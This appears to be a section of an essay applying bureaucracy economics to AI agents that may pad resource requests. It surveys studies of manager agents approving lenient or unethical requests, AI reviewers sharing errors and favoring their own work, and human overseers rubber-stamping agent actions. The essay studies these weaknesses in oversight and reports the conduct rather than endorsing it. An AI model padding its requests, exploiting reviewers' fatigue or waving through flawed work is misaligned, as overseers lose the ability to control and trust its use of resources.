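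The 140-hour limit also assumes that an hour too few does as much harm as an hour too many. If it does four times as much harm, as in the earlier discussion of buffers, then being 40 hours short is as bad as having 160 to spare, and the approver will accept up to 260 hours. Approvers become more willing to grant extra hours out of the same prudence that leads units to request them.

Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter wants as much as possible and knows how much it can get approved. The hoarding argument doesn't depend on either assumption. An honest unit that asks for 120 hours because it is worried about a crash will get them, since 120 is well below 140.

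Romer and Rosenthal tested the agenda-setter model on Oregon school districts. In the 1970s, a district could collect a certain amount of tax without a vote, but needed voters' approval for anything more. In some districts the guaranteed amount was so low that schools would have had to close if voters kept refusing. They found that spending fit the model better than the usual assumption that districts spend what the median voter wants. Where refusal threatened to close the schools, voters tended to accept larger budgets than they would have chosen.

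The model fits these votes imperfectly. A district could hold another vote after losing one, so its proposals were not strictly take-it-or-leave-it. The fallback amounts reflected earlier local decisions rather than chance, and districts with low fallbacks may have differed in other ways. Still, Oregon's voters evidently saw the threat of closure as a problem. In 1987 they changed the state constitution to let a district collect the previous year's amount if a new levy failed. This made rejecting a levy less dangerous, but it also made that amount the new floor.

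Niskanen's legislature is in an even weaker position because it doesn't know what things cost. It accepts any offer whose total value is at least its total price. In the earlier example, where an hour costs $1 and the best amount is 100 hours, 200 hours are worth $200 in total, which is also what they cost. A legislature that can only say yes or no would therefore accept twice the right amount.

The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, thinks a bureau wants a large surplus rather than a large budget. The surplus is the difference between its budget and the lowest cost of delivering what it has promised. He imagines two bureaucrats. Abe has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, while Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger had proposed much the same motive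 in 1974, and Niskanen later accepted it.

With the numbers above, a bureau that wants a surplus would do the right amount of work, 100 hours, but charge the full $150 that the work is worth. None of the work is useless, but the organization pays 50 percent too much. For an AI unit, Friedman's version seems more plausible. A unit has no obvious reason to want a large budget that it must spend on paper, but spare hours protect it against failure even if all it wants is to finish its job. His version is also easier to audit, because comparing what a job cost with what similar jobs cost elsewhere is easier than deciding whether the job was worth doing at all.

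Principals can usually do more than say yes or no, which is the best answer to all these models. A principal who knows that a unit needs 100 hours can grant 100 when it requests 140. Even one who doesn't know can ask for alternatives. Gary Miller and Terry Moe argued in 1983 that Niskanen's result depends on the legislature revealing what it is willing to pay, and that a bureau loses much of its advantage if it must first state its costs for various levels of output. A principal could ask each unit what it would do with 80, 100, 120 and 140 hours. People resent writing four budgets, but an AI unit can do so in minutes. The principal still needs some independent way to check the budgets, because the unit writes all four.

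### A growing total or a badly divided one

The dispute so far mixes two claims, and the definition of hoarding covers both. One is that the organization's total resources grow far beyond what it needs. The other is that some units have too much while others have too little, whatever the total.

A hard cap can defeat the first claim, but it does nothing about the second. In the earlier example, the cap is 2,089 hours and twenty units need 100 each. Suppose ten of them ask for 140 and the other ten ask for the 100 they need. The requests total 2,400, so the principal scales them all down by the same proportion. The units that padded get about 122 hours each, and those that didn't get about 87. The organization has bought the right amount, but half its units don't have enough to do their work. If every unit had padded equally, each would have received about 104 hours and the padding would have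 done no harm.

Companies that ration chips have this kind of problem. Google divides compute among its researchers according to their managers' seniority, according to Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, cited by The Next Web. At the chipmaker Nvidia, research chief Bryan Catanzaro told Goldman that his team's AI models had gained support across the company as more colleagues understood their importance, partly through "better storytelling". The result may have been fair, but a team with an equally good project and a worse storyteller would have got less support.

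Even a public promise may not guarantee a team its compute. In 2023 OpenAI said that it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Half a dozen people familiar with the team doing this research told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share and got far less through the company's regular allocation, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter.

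An organization can therefore buy too much without dividing it badly, or the reverse. The principal can check for overbuying by comparing the total with an independent estimate of need. To check for bad division, someone has to look for units that are waiting for more hours while others leave theirs unused.

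## Does review survive when approval is delegated to AI managers?

The principal can refuse only the requests that reach them. In a large organization, most requests won't, because no person has time to read them all. The principal will let manager agents approve requests up to some amount, and how well those requests are reviewed will depend on how the agents use their authority.

Agency loss is the gap between what a principal wants and what those acting for the principal deliver. Each manager agent between the principal and a unit creates one such gap, and the gaps in a chain of managers may compound or correct each other.

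### What gets lost between levels

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modeled the loss along a chain. Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. An organization with n levels, counting the top and the bottom, has n − 1 handovers. If a is the same at each of them, the bottom level carries out this fraction of what the top intended:

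aⁿ⁻¹

| Levels | a = 0.95 | a = 0.90 | a = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
| 4 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 81% | 66% | 41% |

The earlier example of twenty units had four levels: a principal, two layers of manager agents, and the units. If each level carries out 90 percent of what the level above wants, the units carry out 73 percent of what the principal wants.

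Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote Williamson's two reasons for control loss. The first is that people distort information when they pass it on. Williamson cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people copy a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy. After eighteen copies, the drawing was recognizably a cat. The second is that executives who take on more subordinates have less attention for each. Williamson thought that control loss would occur even if subordinates had exactly the same goals as their superiors, and that it would be worse if they didn't.

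Some of this may not carry over to AI. The economists Marris and Mueller objected in 1980 that monitoring can correct errors along the chain, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that monitoring can't make a copy more faithful than its original. The reply is weaker for software, because a unit at the bottom can read the principal's own words instead of a copy of a copy. Manager agents may also be able to supervise more subordinates than people can, which would mean fewer levels. A hundred workers require three levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has five.

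Information going up is harder to protect, since the principal can't read everything the units write and has to rely on summaries. *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an essay on the website Strange Loop Canon, describes a simulation in which five agents with different jobs at a fictional service company dealt with an outage at an important customer. The finance agent wrote a line about "release timing" that left out a decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent worked from that line and omitted the decision altogether, and the operations agent updated the work order from engineering's version. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause. Its billing system showed the service deadline clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to require a review and a credit for the customer. All five agents had seen decisive evidence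 in the fifth round, but none corrected the record. A single agent in the same scenario did not drift this way.

The agents behaved well in several scenarios tried before this one, so the simulation can't show how often such drift occurs. It does show that honest agents can give their managers a false picture.

Control loss alone doesn't predict hoarding, however. If a quarter of the principal's intentions aren't carried out, some units may get too many hours and others too few. The errors produce a surplus only if approvers tend to err in favor of the units below them.

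### Supervisors who side with their subordinates

Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), published as an article in 1986, explains why supervisors might do so. In his main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the principal. A supervisor who earns a fixed wage and can't make side deals has no reason to lie, so the principal learns what the supervisor knows by paying only that wage.

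Suppose the principal pays the supervisor less when the report lists more faults, and expects the supervisor to pass the penalty on to the worker. The supervisor and worker do better if the supervisor always reports few faults and they share the gain. The report then contains no information, so the principal might as well not employ a supervisor.

The side payment is rarely money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers. In return the foremen got a calmer workshop, and the workers blamed higher management when something went wrong. Such deals are easier to sustain in long relationships, so an organization can rotate supervisors, hire outside auditors, or replace a supervisor's judgment with fixed rules. It can also give the supervisor a fixed amount to divide among subordinates, which still allows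 favoritism but keeps the supervisor from being generous to everyone.

An AI unit cannot offer its manager agent a job or money, but it can offer results. If the principal judges the manager by whether its units meet their deadlines, generous resource grants make both the manager and the unit look good at the organization's expense, even if neither proposes a deal.

Tirole's remedies are easy to apply to software. The principal can send each request to a new copy of the manager agent with no memory of the unit, which ends any long relationship between them. But every copy has the same inclinations, so this doesn't help if the model is lenient to begin with.

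### Project Vend's AI chief executive

A model can be lenient without getting anything in return, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) illustrates. In the experiment's first phase, an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a chief executive agent named Seymour Cash as its manager.

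Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back. Cash's stated rules were strict. It had to approve every financial decision, and no price could have a margin below 50 percent. Claudius then repeatedly asked Cash to approve lenient treatment for customers. Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 percent.

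| Concession to customers | Change after the chief executive arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Free items | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

A discount gives up part of the revenue from a sale, while a refund or credit gives up all of it. On a $10 item, one refund costs as much as five discounts of 20 percent. Cash had restricted discounts while the more expensive refunds and credits grew. An organization that rations processor-hours could have the same problem if its manager agents freely approve storage or new sub-agents instead.

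The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the chief executive, Cash. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius could also now see what it had paid for each item. A third agent, which made custom merchandise, was more successful than Cash, in part because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's.

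Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic writes that they shared many blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent flagged a problem. A staff member had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The second agent's approval added no protection because that agent had missed the ban too.

This is weak evidence about hoarding, because the requests were for concessions to customers, not for compute or money for Claudius's own use. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the requests deserved approval, and it changed the models, tools and instructions during the same phase, so nobody can isolate the effect of adding a chief executive. But Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A manager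 agent with that tendency might approve requests for processor-hours just as readily.

### When every layer must approve

So far, each extra layer has been another place for something to go wrong, but it is also another chance to reject a request. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared centralized and decentralized decisions in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986) and extended the analysis in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). In their hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in their polyarchy one approval from anyone is enough. In both, the reviewers all want the same thing but make mistakes.

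Suppose each reviewer approves 90 percent of sound requests and 50 percent of padded ones, and can only say yes or no.

| Arrangement | Sound requests approved | Padded requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 50% |
| Three independent reviewers, all must approve | 73% | 12.5% |
| Three identical reviewers, all must approve | 90% | 50% |
| Three independent reviewers, any one can approve | 99.9% | 87.5% |

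If each reviewer approves half of the padded requests it sees, three independent reviewers in a row let through one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Three identical reviewers let through half, the same as a single reviewer, because the second and third repeat the first one's decision.

The last row also describes a unit that can resubmit a refused request to a different manager agent. If it gets three tries, seven in eight of its padded requests are eventually approved. A principal who wants the protection of a hierarchy therefore has to ensure that one manager agent's refusal binds the others.

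Even when reviewers are independent, adding more of them blocks more sound requests. Three reviewers turn down 27 percent of sound requests, while one turns down 10 percent. If approving a sound request gains as much as approving a padded one loses, three reviewers are better than one only when fewer than about 69 percent of requests are sound. Sah and Stiglitz argue more generally that extra scrutiny helps when proposals are poor and can do harm when they are mostly good.

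### How independent are AI reviewers?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far AI models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If r is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models are worth this many independent ones:

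k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model and far below the 94 percent that Kohli calculated for independent judges. Item difficulty explained only a small part of this shortfall. Two other sets of sentences gave similar results, and people judging the same material were more independent than the models.

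Other studies found the same pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026) used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, and its 21 judge set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel did better than any of its members, so combining correlated judges can still help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

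We can apply these correlations to the example of three reviewers who each approve half of padded requests. In the simplest case, all three make the same decision a fraction r of the time and decide independently otherwise, so ⅛ + ⅜r of padded requests get past all three.

| Three reviewers | Correlation r | Padded requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 12.5% |
| From different model families | 0.34 | 25% |
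| From the same model family | 0.53 | 32% |
| Identical | 1 | 50% |

On these numbers, a chain of AI reviewers keeps part of the protection that Sah and Stiglitz describe, and mixing model families keeps somewhat more. But the correlations come from models judging sentences and product labels, and nobody knows whether they would be similar for budget requests.

A more serious reason to expect reviewers to agree about hoarding is that they may all see the same form, which doesn't show the excess. AI reviewers from different companies, and even human reviewers, would then mostly approve a request that is reasonable on its own. If each independently approves 95 percent of such requests, 86 percent still pass three reviews in a row. A single reviewer would do far better than all three if it also saw how much of its last grant the unit had used and caught half the padded requests as a result.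 An extra layer is therefore most useful when it has information that the layers below lacked.

A human principal at the top could add some independence, unless they are tired or rushed. But a principal who sees only a manager agent's summary and recommendation will tend to repeat that agent's mistakes.

### Does a model go easy on its own kind?

An AI judge can seem to favor similar models when it only shares their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had some models grade the answers of others and found that each judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially models from the same provider. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. A manager agent could likewise approve an inflated estimate because it would have made the same estimate itself.

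In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are more lenient toward actions presented as their own. Ten models rated the quality or risk of computer code and other actions. In one condition, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In another, the model rated the same action in a conversation where it appeared to have just taken that action itself. The models tended to rate the action as safer and more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one setting, they were also five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw caused by a planted instruction. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help.

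The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just produced, and weak or absent when the work came from another model or a person. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. So a manager agent won't necessarily favor a unit just because both run on the same model. The risk is greater if the manager agent helped draft the request or decides on it in the conversation where it planned the work. An inexpensive precaution may be to have a separate copy of the manager agent review each request in a new conversation, which is the baseline Khullar and colleagues used. This would reduce the bias toward its own work but not the shared errors.

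### Teams that approve each other's work

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a model keeps to the same standards in a team as it does alone. They gave twelve tasks both to single agents and to teams. Ten of the tasks were to write a business plan, each based on a situation where a US agency had penalized a real company. For these tasks, the team was an AI consultancy in which managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails and one agent wrote the final proposal.

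In the other two tasks, a project manager agent divided a programming job among coding agents, which had to approve each other's work. One program recommended news articles, and false stories drew more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The researchers scored business results and ethics from 0 to 1. AI graders judged the business plans, and the researchers ran the programs on test data. With Anthropic's model Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent in all three settings. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's.

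| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Shen and colleagues, in a shorter account of the study, give scores for a task in which a bank wanted more profit from its loans. The single agent refused to target poor borrowers and scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics. Across the consultancy tasks, refusals by single agents explain only about 22 percent of the ethics gap between single agents and teams. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

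When reviewing a colleague's work, coding agents tended to run the existing tests and approve it without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In one run, an agent approved a plan that maximized misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. In the consultancy, when agents raised ethical objections, others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, since each can assume that someone else is responsible. Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic leaves out this possibility because it takes each reviewer's error rate as given.

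But the gap varies by model and task. It nearly closed with the newer Opus 4.5 in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but stayed the same for news recommendations. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. The organization's structure made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

The study also doesn't measure hoarding. No agent asked for a budget, and no approver had to decide how much to grant. Its closest finding is that agents with narrow assignments tended to drop concerns those assignments didn't mention. Thrift across the whole organization could be such a concern. A manager agent whose instructions mention only a deadline has little reason to ask whether another unit needs the hours more.

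The sepsis task even suggests the opposite risk, that an AI organization told to save resources may save too much. Spending less was part of the stated goal, and the Opus 4.1 teams found cheaper treatment policies than the single agents did but missed more sick patients. The principal's instructions to the manager agents could therefore matter more than the number of managers.

### Are the losses bounded?

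Defenders of delegation have a general reply from economics. Principals have always relied on agents who know more than they do, and research on principal-agent relationships usually finds losses that are real but limited. The economist Robin Hanson has cited this finding to argue against predictions that agency failures by advanced AI will leave people catastrophically worse off.

One limit on waste is that the principal can stop delegating. Suppose AI units could bring an organization $100,000 a month, and the next best way of doing the work would bring in $70,000. A principal who sees the figures will switch once the units' waste exceeds $30,000. But if the alternative brings in only $20,000, the units can waste up to $80,000 before it makes sense to replace them. The limit loosens as the units become more useful relative to the alternative, and it works only if the principal notices the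 waste.

Researchers also often measure agency rents, meaning what agents gain beyond the least they would accept for the job. Rents can be zero even when losses are large. In Tirole's model, a principal who expects the supervisor and worker to collude offers them terms that leave neither better off than they would be elsewhere, but still loses the information an honest supervisor would have provided. Similarly, a unit may get no benefit from 40 spare hours that cost the organization money, so small rents are poor evidence against hoarding.

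The reply is stronger against the claim that layers of management alone could cause runaway growth in the total. In the earlier example, two layers of manager agents each rounded requests up by 5 percent, which added about 10 percent. Four layers would add about 22 percent, and few organizations would need more than four, since that is enough for 160,000 units if each manager agent handles twenty subordinates. Growth would run away only if manager agents rounded up again in each new cycle of requests, from a baseline that already included the previous increase.

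A principal can also set a limit directly by giving each manager agent a fixed pool of hours, much like Tirole's supervisor, who has a fixed amount to divide. With a cap of 2,089 hours and four manager agents each managing five units, each pool would be about 522 hours. A lenient manager agent could still favor one unit, but only by taking hours from its other four. The principal would then judge four pools instead of twenty allocations, but each manager agent would have good reasons to want a larger pool.

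## How much can one principal review?

Manager agents can handle most requests, but some will still reach the principal, and each takes time to understand. A principal who runs short of time can still refuse requests, but has less and less basis for deciding which ones to refuse.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority goes to whoever has the relevant information. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may defer to the top executives, who often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

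In their model, a subordinate looks into several projects and recommends one. The principal can look into them too, though this takes effort. A principal who learns enough picks the project they like best, whatever the subordinate recommended, while one who learns nothing approves the recommendation. Approving it is sensible because some of the projects would do harm, and an uninformed principal who overruled the subordinate might pick one of those.

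Suppose the best project is worth B to the principal, and the subordinate's favorite is worth a fraction α of that on average. If the principal has time to investigate a share E of decisions, and the subordinate always has a project to recommend, the average decision is worth

E × B + (1 − E) × α × B

before the cost of the principal's time. With B at $100 and α at 0.8, a principal who investigates everything gets $100 per decision, one who investigates a fifth gets $84, and one who investigates nothing gets $80. In the middle case, subordinates have real authority over four decisions in five, yet the principal loses only $16 per decision because their aims are mostly the same. On the other hand, all that investigating recovers just $4 of the $20 at stake.

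A principal with more subordinates has less attention for each, so real authority moves down to them even if the formal rules stay the same. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal should accept some overload, taking on more subordinates than would be optimal if everyone's effort stayed the same. An overloaded principal can credibly promise not to interfere, and subordinates work harder at finding good projects when they expect to be overruled less. This benefit may not carry over to AI units, since a language model has no obvious reason to work less hard when someone keeps overruling it, but the principal would still lose control.

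Urgency, like overload, leads the principal to check less, because every hour of checking delays a project's benefits. If the subordinate is trustworthy enough, the principal may not check at all. Many requests from AI units could be urgent in this sense, because a unit that lacks the processor time to work produces nothing while the principal reviews its request. Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate may have a reason to propose a project late if the principal would dislike it. The principal will therefore tend to give last-minute requests less attention than early ones, even though they may need more.

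Limited attention causes mistakes even when everyone wants the same thing. *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention* (Geanakoplos and Milgrom, 1988; journal version 1991) assumes no conflict of goals. Its managers divide resources among units without knowing exactly what each unit's work costs, and they have to choose what to learn as well as what to do. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) explains that the error in a manager's estimate in this model is inversely proportional to the time spent studying the unit, so a manager who spends a fifth as long makes an error five times as large.

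More managers have more time between them, so the best number of managers rises with the value of information and falls with their wages. Manager agents cost little, which is a reason to have many, though delegating to them has its own losses. Each manager in the model receives an amount from above and splits it among those below, so inattentive managers can divide the total badly but can't increase it, as under a hard cap. An organization that sets its total by adding up requests lacks this protection.

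### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose a full review takes six minutes, in which the principal reads the reason for a request, checks how much of its last grant the unit used, and sees whether another unit has the same resource to spare. The principal can do 80 of these reviews in an eight-hour day. If 400 requests arrive that day, the principal can review one in five.

The principal could instead give every request 72 seconds. But if Geanakoplos and Milgrom's rule holds, a judgment that is typically off by $10 after six minutes would be off by $50 after 72 seconds.

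Most people in this position would read the largest requests first. That works well if padding is roughly proportional to the size of a request. It works badly if the padding sits in the small ones:

| Requests | Number a day | Size of each | Padding in each | Total requested | Total padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80 | $500 | $20 | $40,000 | $1,600 |
| Small | 320 | $100 | $25 | $32,000 | $8,000 |

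The principal reads all 80 large requests and removes all the padding from them. These requests account for 56 percent of the money but only 17 percent of the padding. The other $8,000 of padding per day goes through in amounts of $25 and adds up to $2 million over 250 working days.

This can happen without planning, because units may estimate large jobs more carefully or ask for small amounts as work comes up. A unit that learned where the principal stops reading would also have a reason to split a $500 request into five.

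The principal may even choose not to look at small requests. Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior can gain from a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters, since this preserves their initiative elsewhere. Under such a policy, the principal never reviews unimportant requests, even when they add up to a large total.

Reviewing a different 80 requests would barely help. A random selection would contain about $1,920 of padding. A selection of only small requests would contain $2,000, or 21 percent of the total, which is the most that 80 reviews can remove directly.

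The one advantage of a random selection is that the principal can use it to learn about the requests nobody read. It would include about 64 small requests with an average excess of about $25. If the excess varies by about $25 between requests, the average of 64 is typically within about $3 of the true average. The principal could then estimate the padding in all 320 small requests at $8,000, give or take $1,000, and cut them all by a quarter. Like any uniform cut, this would be unfair to units that hadn't padded.

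### How people respond to approval prompts

Evidence from people who supervise AI agents suggests that a principal reads less carefully at the end of the day than at the beginning. This arithmetic doesn't account for that decline.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent.

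A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests without reading them, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Aghion and Tirole similarly note that counting how often a boss overrules subordinates can mislead, because subordinates may not propose what they expect the boss to refuse.

An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

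Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, was announcing that the automated reviewer would replace prompts by default for many customers, and benefits if people let the agent work longer without interruption. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this might have made them more careful than usual. Some of the decline could have come from quick, careless testers reaching more prompts than the others.

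An independent study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, comes closer to budget requests. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of those seven. Of these participants, around a third approved a $25 airport lounge pass and around a third approved $12 of travel insurance, neither of which the user had requested.

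These participants averaged 142 seconds on their decisions, or about eight seconds per action. At that speed, a principal could approve 400 requests in 53 minutes, and the records would show a human decision for each.

Yan also tested two ways of reducing the burden:

| How participants reviewed actions | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% |
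| A model screens actions first | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

The screening model passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. In the last group, people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. A principal equally reluctant to commit would struggle to set a hard cap and keep to it. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

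The comparison between groups has weaknesses. Nobody was spending real money, and after the initial random assignment, Yan recruited more people directly into the group that set rules.

Repeated approvals do not reliably show what a person wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely they checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task and the time they had. The researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. A manager agent that learns what to approve from the principal's past decisions could learn to grant whatever the principal was too tired to question.

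Many people stop reviewing. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off. The 2026 study *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt hadn't made the effect clear, typically because it showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request for $100 has a similar fault if it doesn't show what the unit has already received.

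### Reviewing totals instead of items

Claude Code can present a plan before starting a large task. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approving each action as a practice already under strain and lists reviewing plans among the alternatives.

The two rejection rates don't come from a controlled comparison. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and are more likely to need changes, and sending one back before work begins wastes little effort. A plan also lists steps rather than adding up grants. Still, the difference is some reason to think a principal would look harder at one statement of everything a unit has asked for than at its hundredth small request.

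Another reason to review totals is that excess is easier to detect in them than in single requests. In the earlier example, a small job needs $75 and the unit asks for $100. Suppose the true cost of such jobs varies by about $30. The principal then can't distinguish a $25 excess on one request from an ordinary expensive job. When the principal adds requests together, the total excess grows in proportion to the number of requests, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

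| Small requests added together | Excess | Typical chance variation | Excess ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $30 | 0.8 |
| 16 (one unit's requests for a day) | $400 | $120 | 3.3 |
| 80 (one unit's requests for five days) | $2,000 | $268 | 7.5 |

After a day, the excess is more than three times what chance would normally produce, and after a week it is easy to see. If the 400 requests come from twenty units, the principal also has time to look for it, with 24 minutes to review each unit's total.

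The method depends on knowing that these jobs should cost about $75, because an estimate based on last month's padded requests would be $100. It also works less well when the errors have a common cause, as do estimates of total need. A review at the end of the day comes after the units have received the money, so it can only correct the next day's grants.

A total can also look right when the work behind it is wrong. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that asked an agent to compute the average speed of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the error only when they looked at the agent's steps. A budget total can similarly hide one unit's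 shortage behind another's surplus, so the principal still has to look at some of the parts.

An automated reviewer could take over some of this work, since it doesn't tire, but Anthropic's 89 percent figure is weak evidence of how well it would do. Anthropic's reviewer judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. Asking for $25 too much is not dangerous, and a unit has permission to ask, so such a reviewer could do its job perfectly and still pass every padded request. Even for judging danger, the reviewer doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high, according to Anthropic's earlier post.

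Claude Code counts the actions its automated reviewer blocks and returns the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A budget reviewer could similarly count grants, approving a unit's small requests until they reach $1,000 in a day and then sending the unit's whole record to the principal. In the example, each unit asks for $1,600 a day in small amounts, so the principal would receive twenty records. Reviewing them at six minutes each would take two hours and leave time for 60 of the 80 large requests.

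Limiting the number of requests would save time too. Aghion and Tirole observe that a project's financial return doesn't reflect how much of the principal's attention it uses, and they suggest holding projects that need more attention to a higher standard. An organization could apply this by allowing each unit only a few requests a day. But a unit that can't easily come back for more has a good reason to ask for a larger buffer the first time, so the limit may save attention but increase padding.

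### The 2026 debate over human review

Some large technology companies have begun to argue that people shouldn't approve each action. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security. He expects that someone repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one. He compares this to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency.

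Brandwine would instead hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for whatever it does, within limits on what the agent can do. Amazon gives each agent its own identity and logs on whose behalf it acted. Such logs would make it easy to add up what one person's agents had received, but someone would still have to do so and act on the total. Holding people responsible after the fact also works better for an outage, which everyone notices, than for a surplus that builds up gradually.

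According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon also introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI help, after internal documents linked such changes to a series of incidents. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer caused it by following bad advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Having an expert examine a few important changes is different from asking a user to click through hundreds of prompts.

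Passi and Singh also want to keep people involved, but they argue that human review can exist on paper and fail in practice, much as formal authority can exist without real authority. To step in usefully, reviewers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing and be able to direct it. The organization also has to give them time, training and the authority to stop the work. Otherwise, they may take the blame for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people need a way to see what is happening without relying on the agent. For a principal, this means having usage records to compare with a unit's own account of why it needs more.

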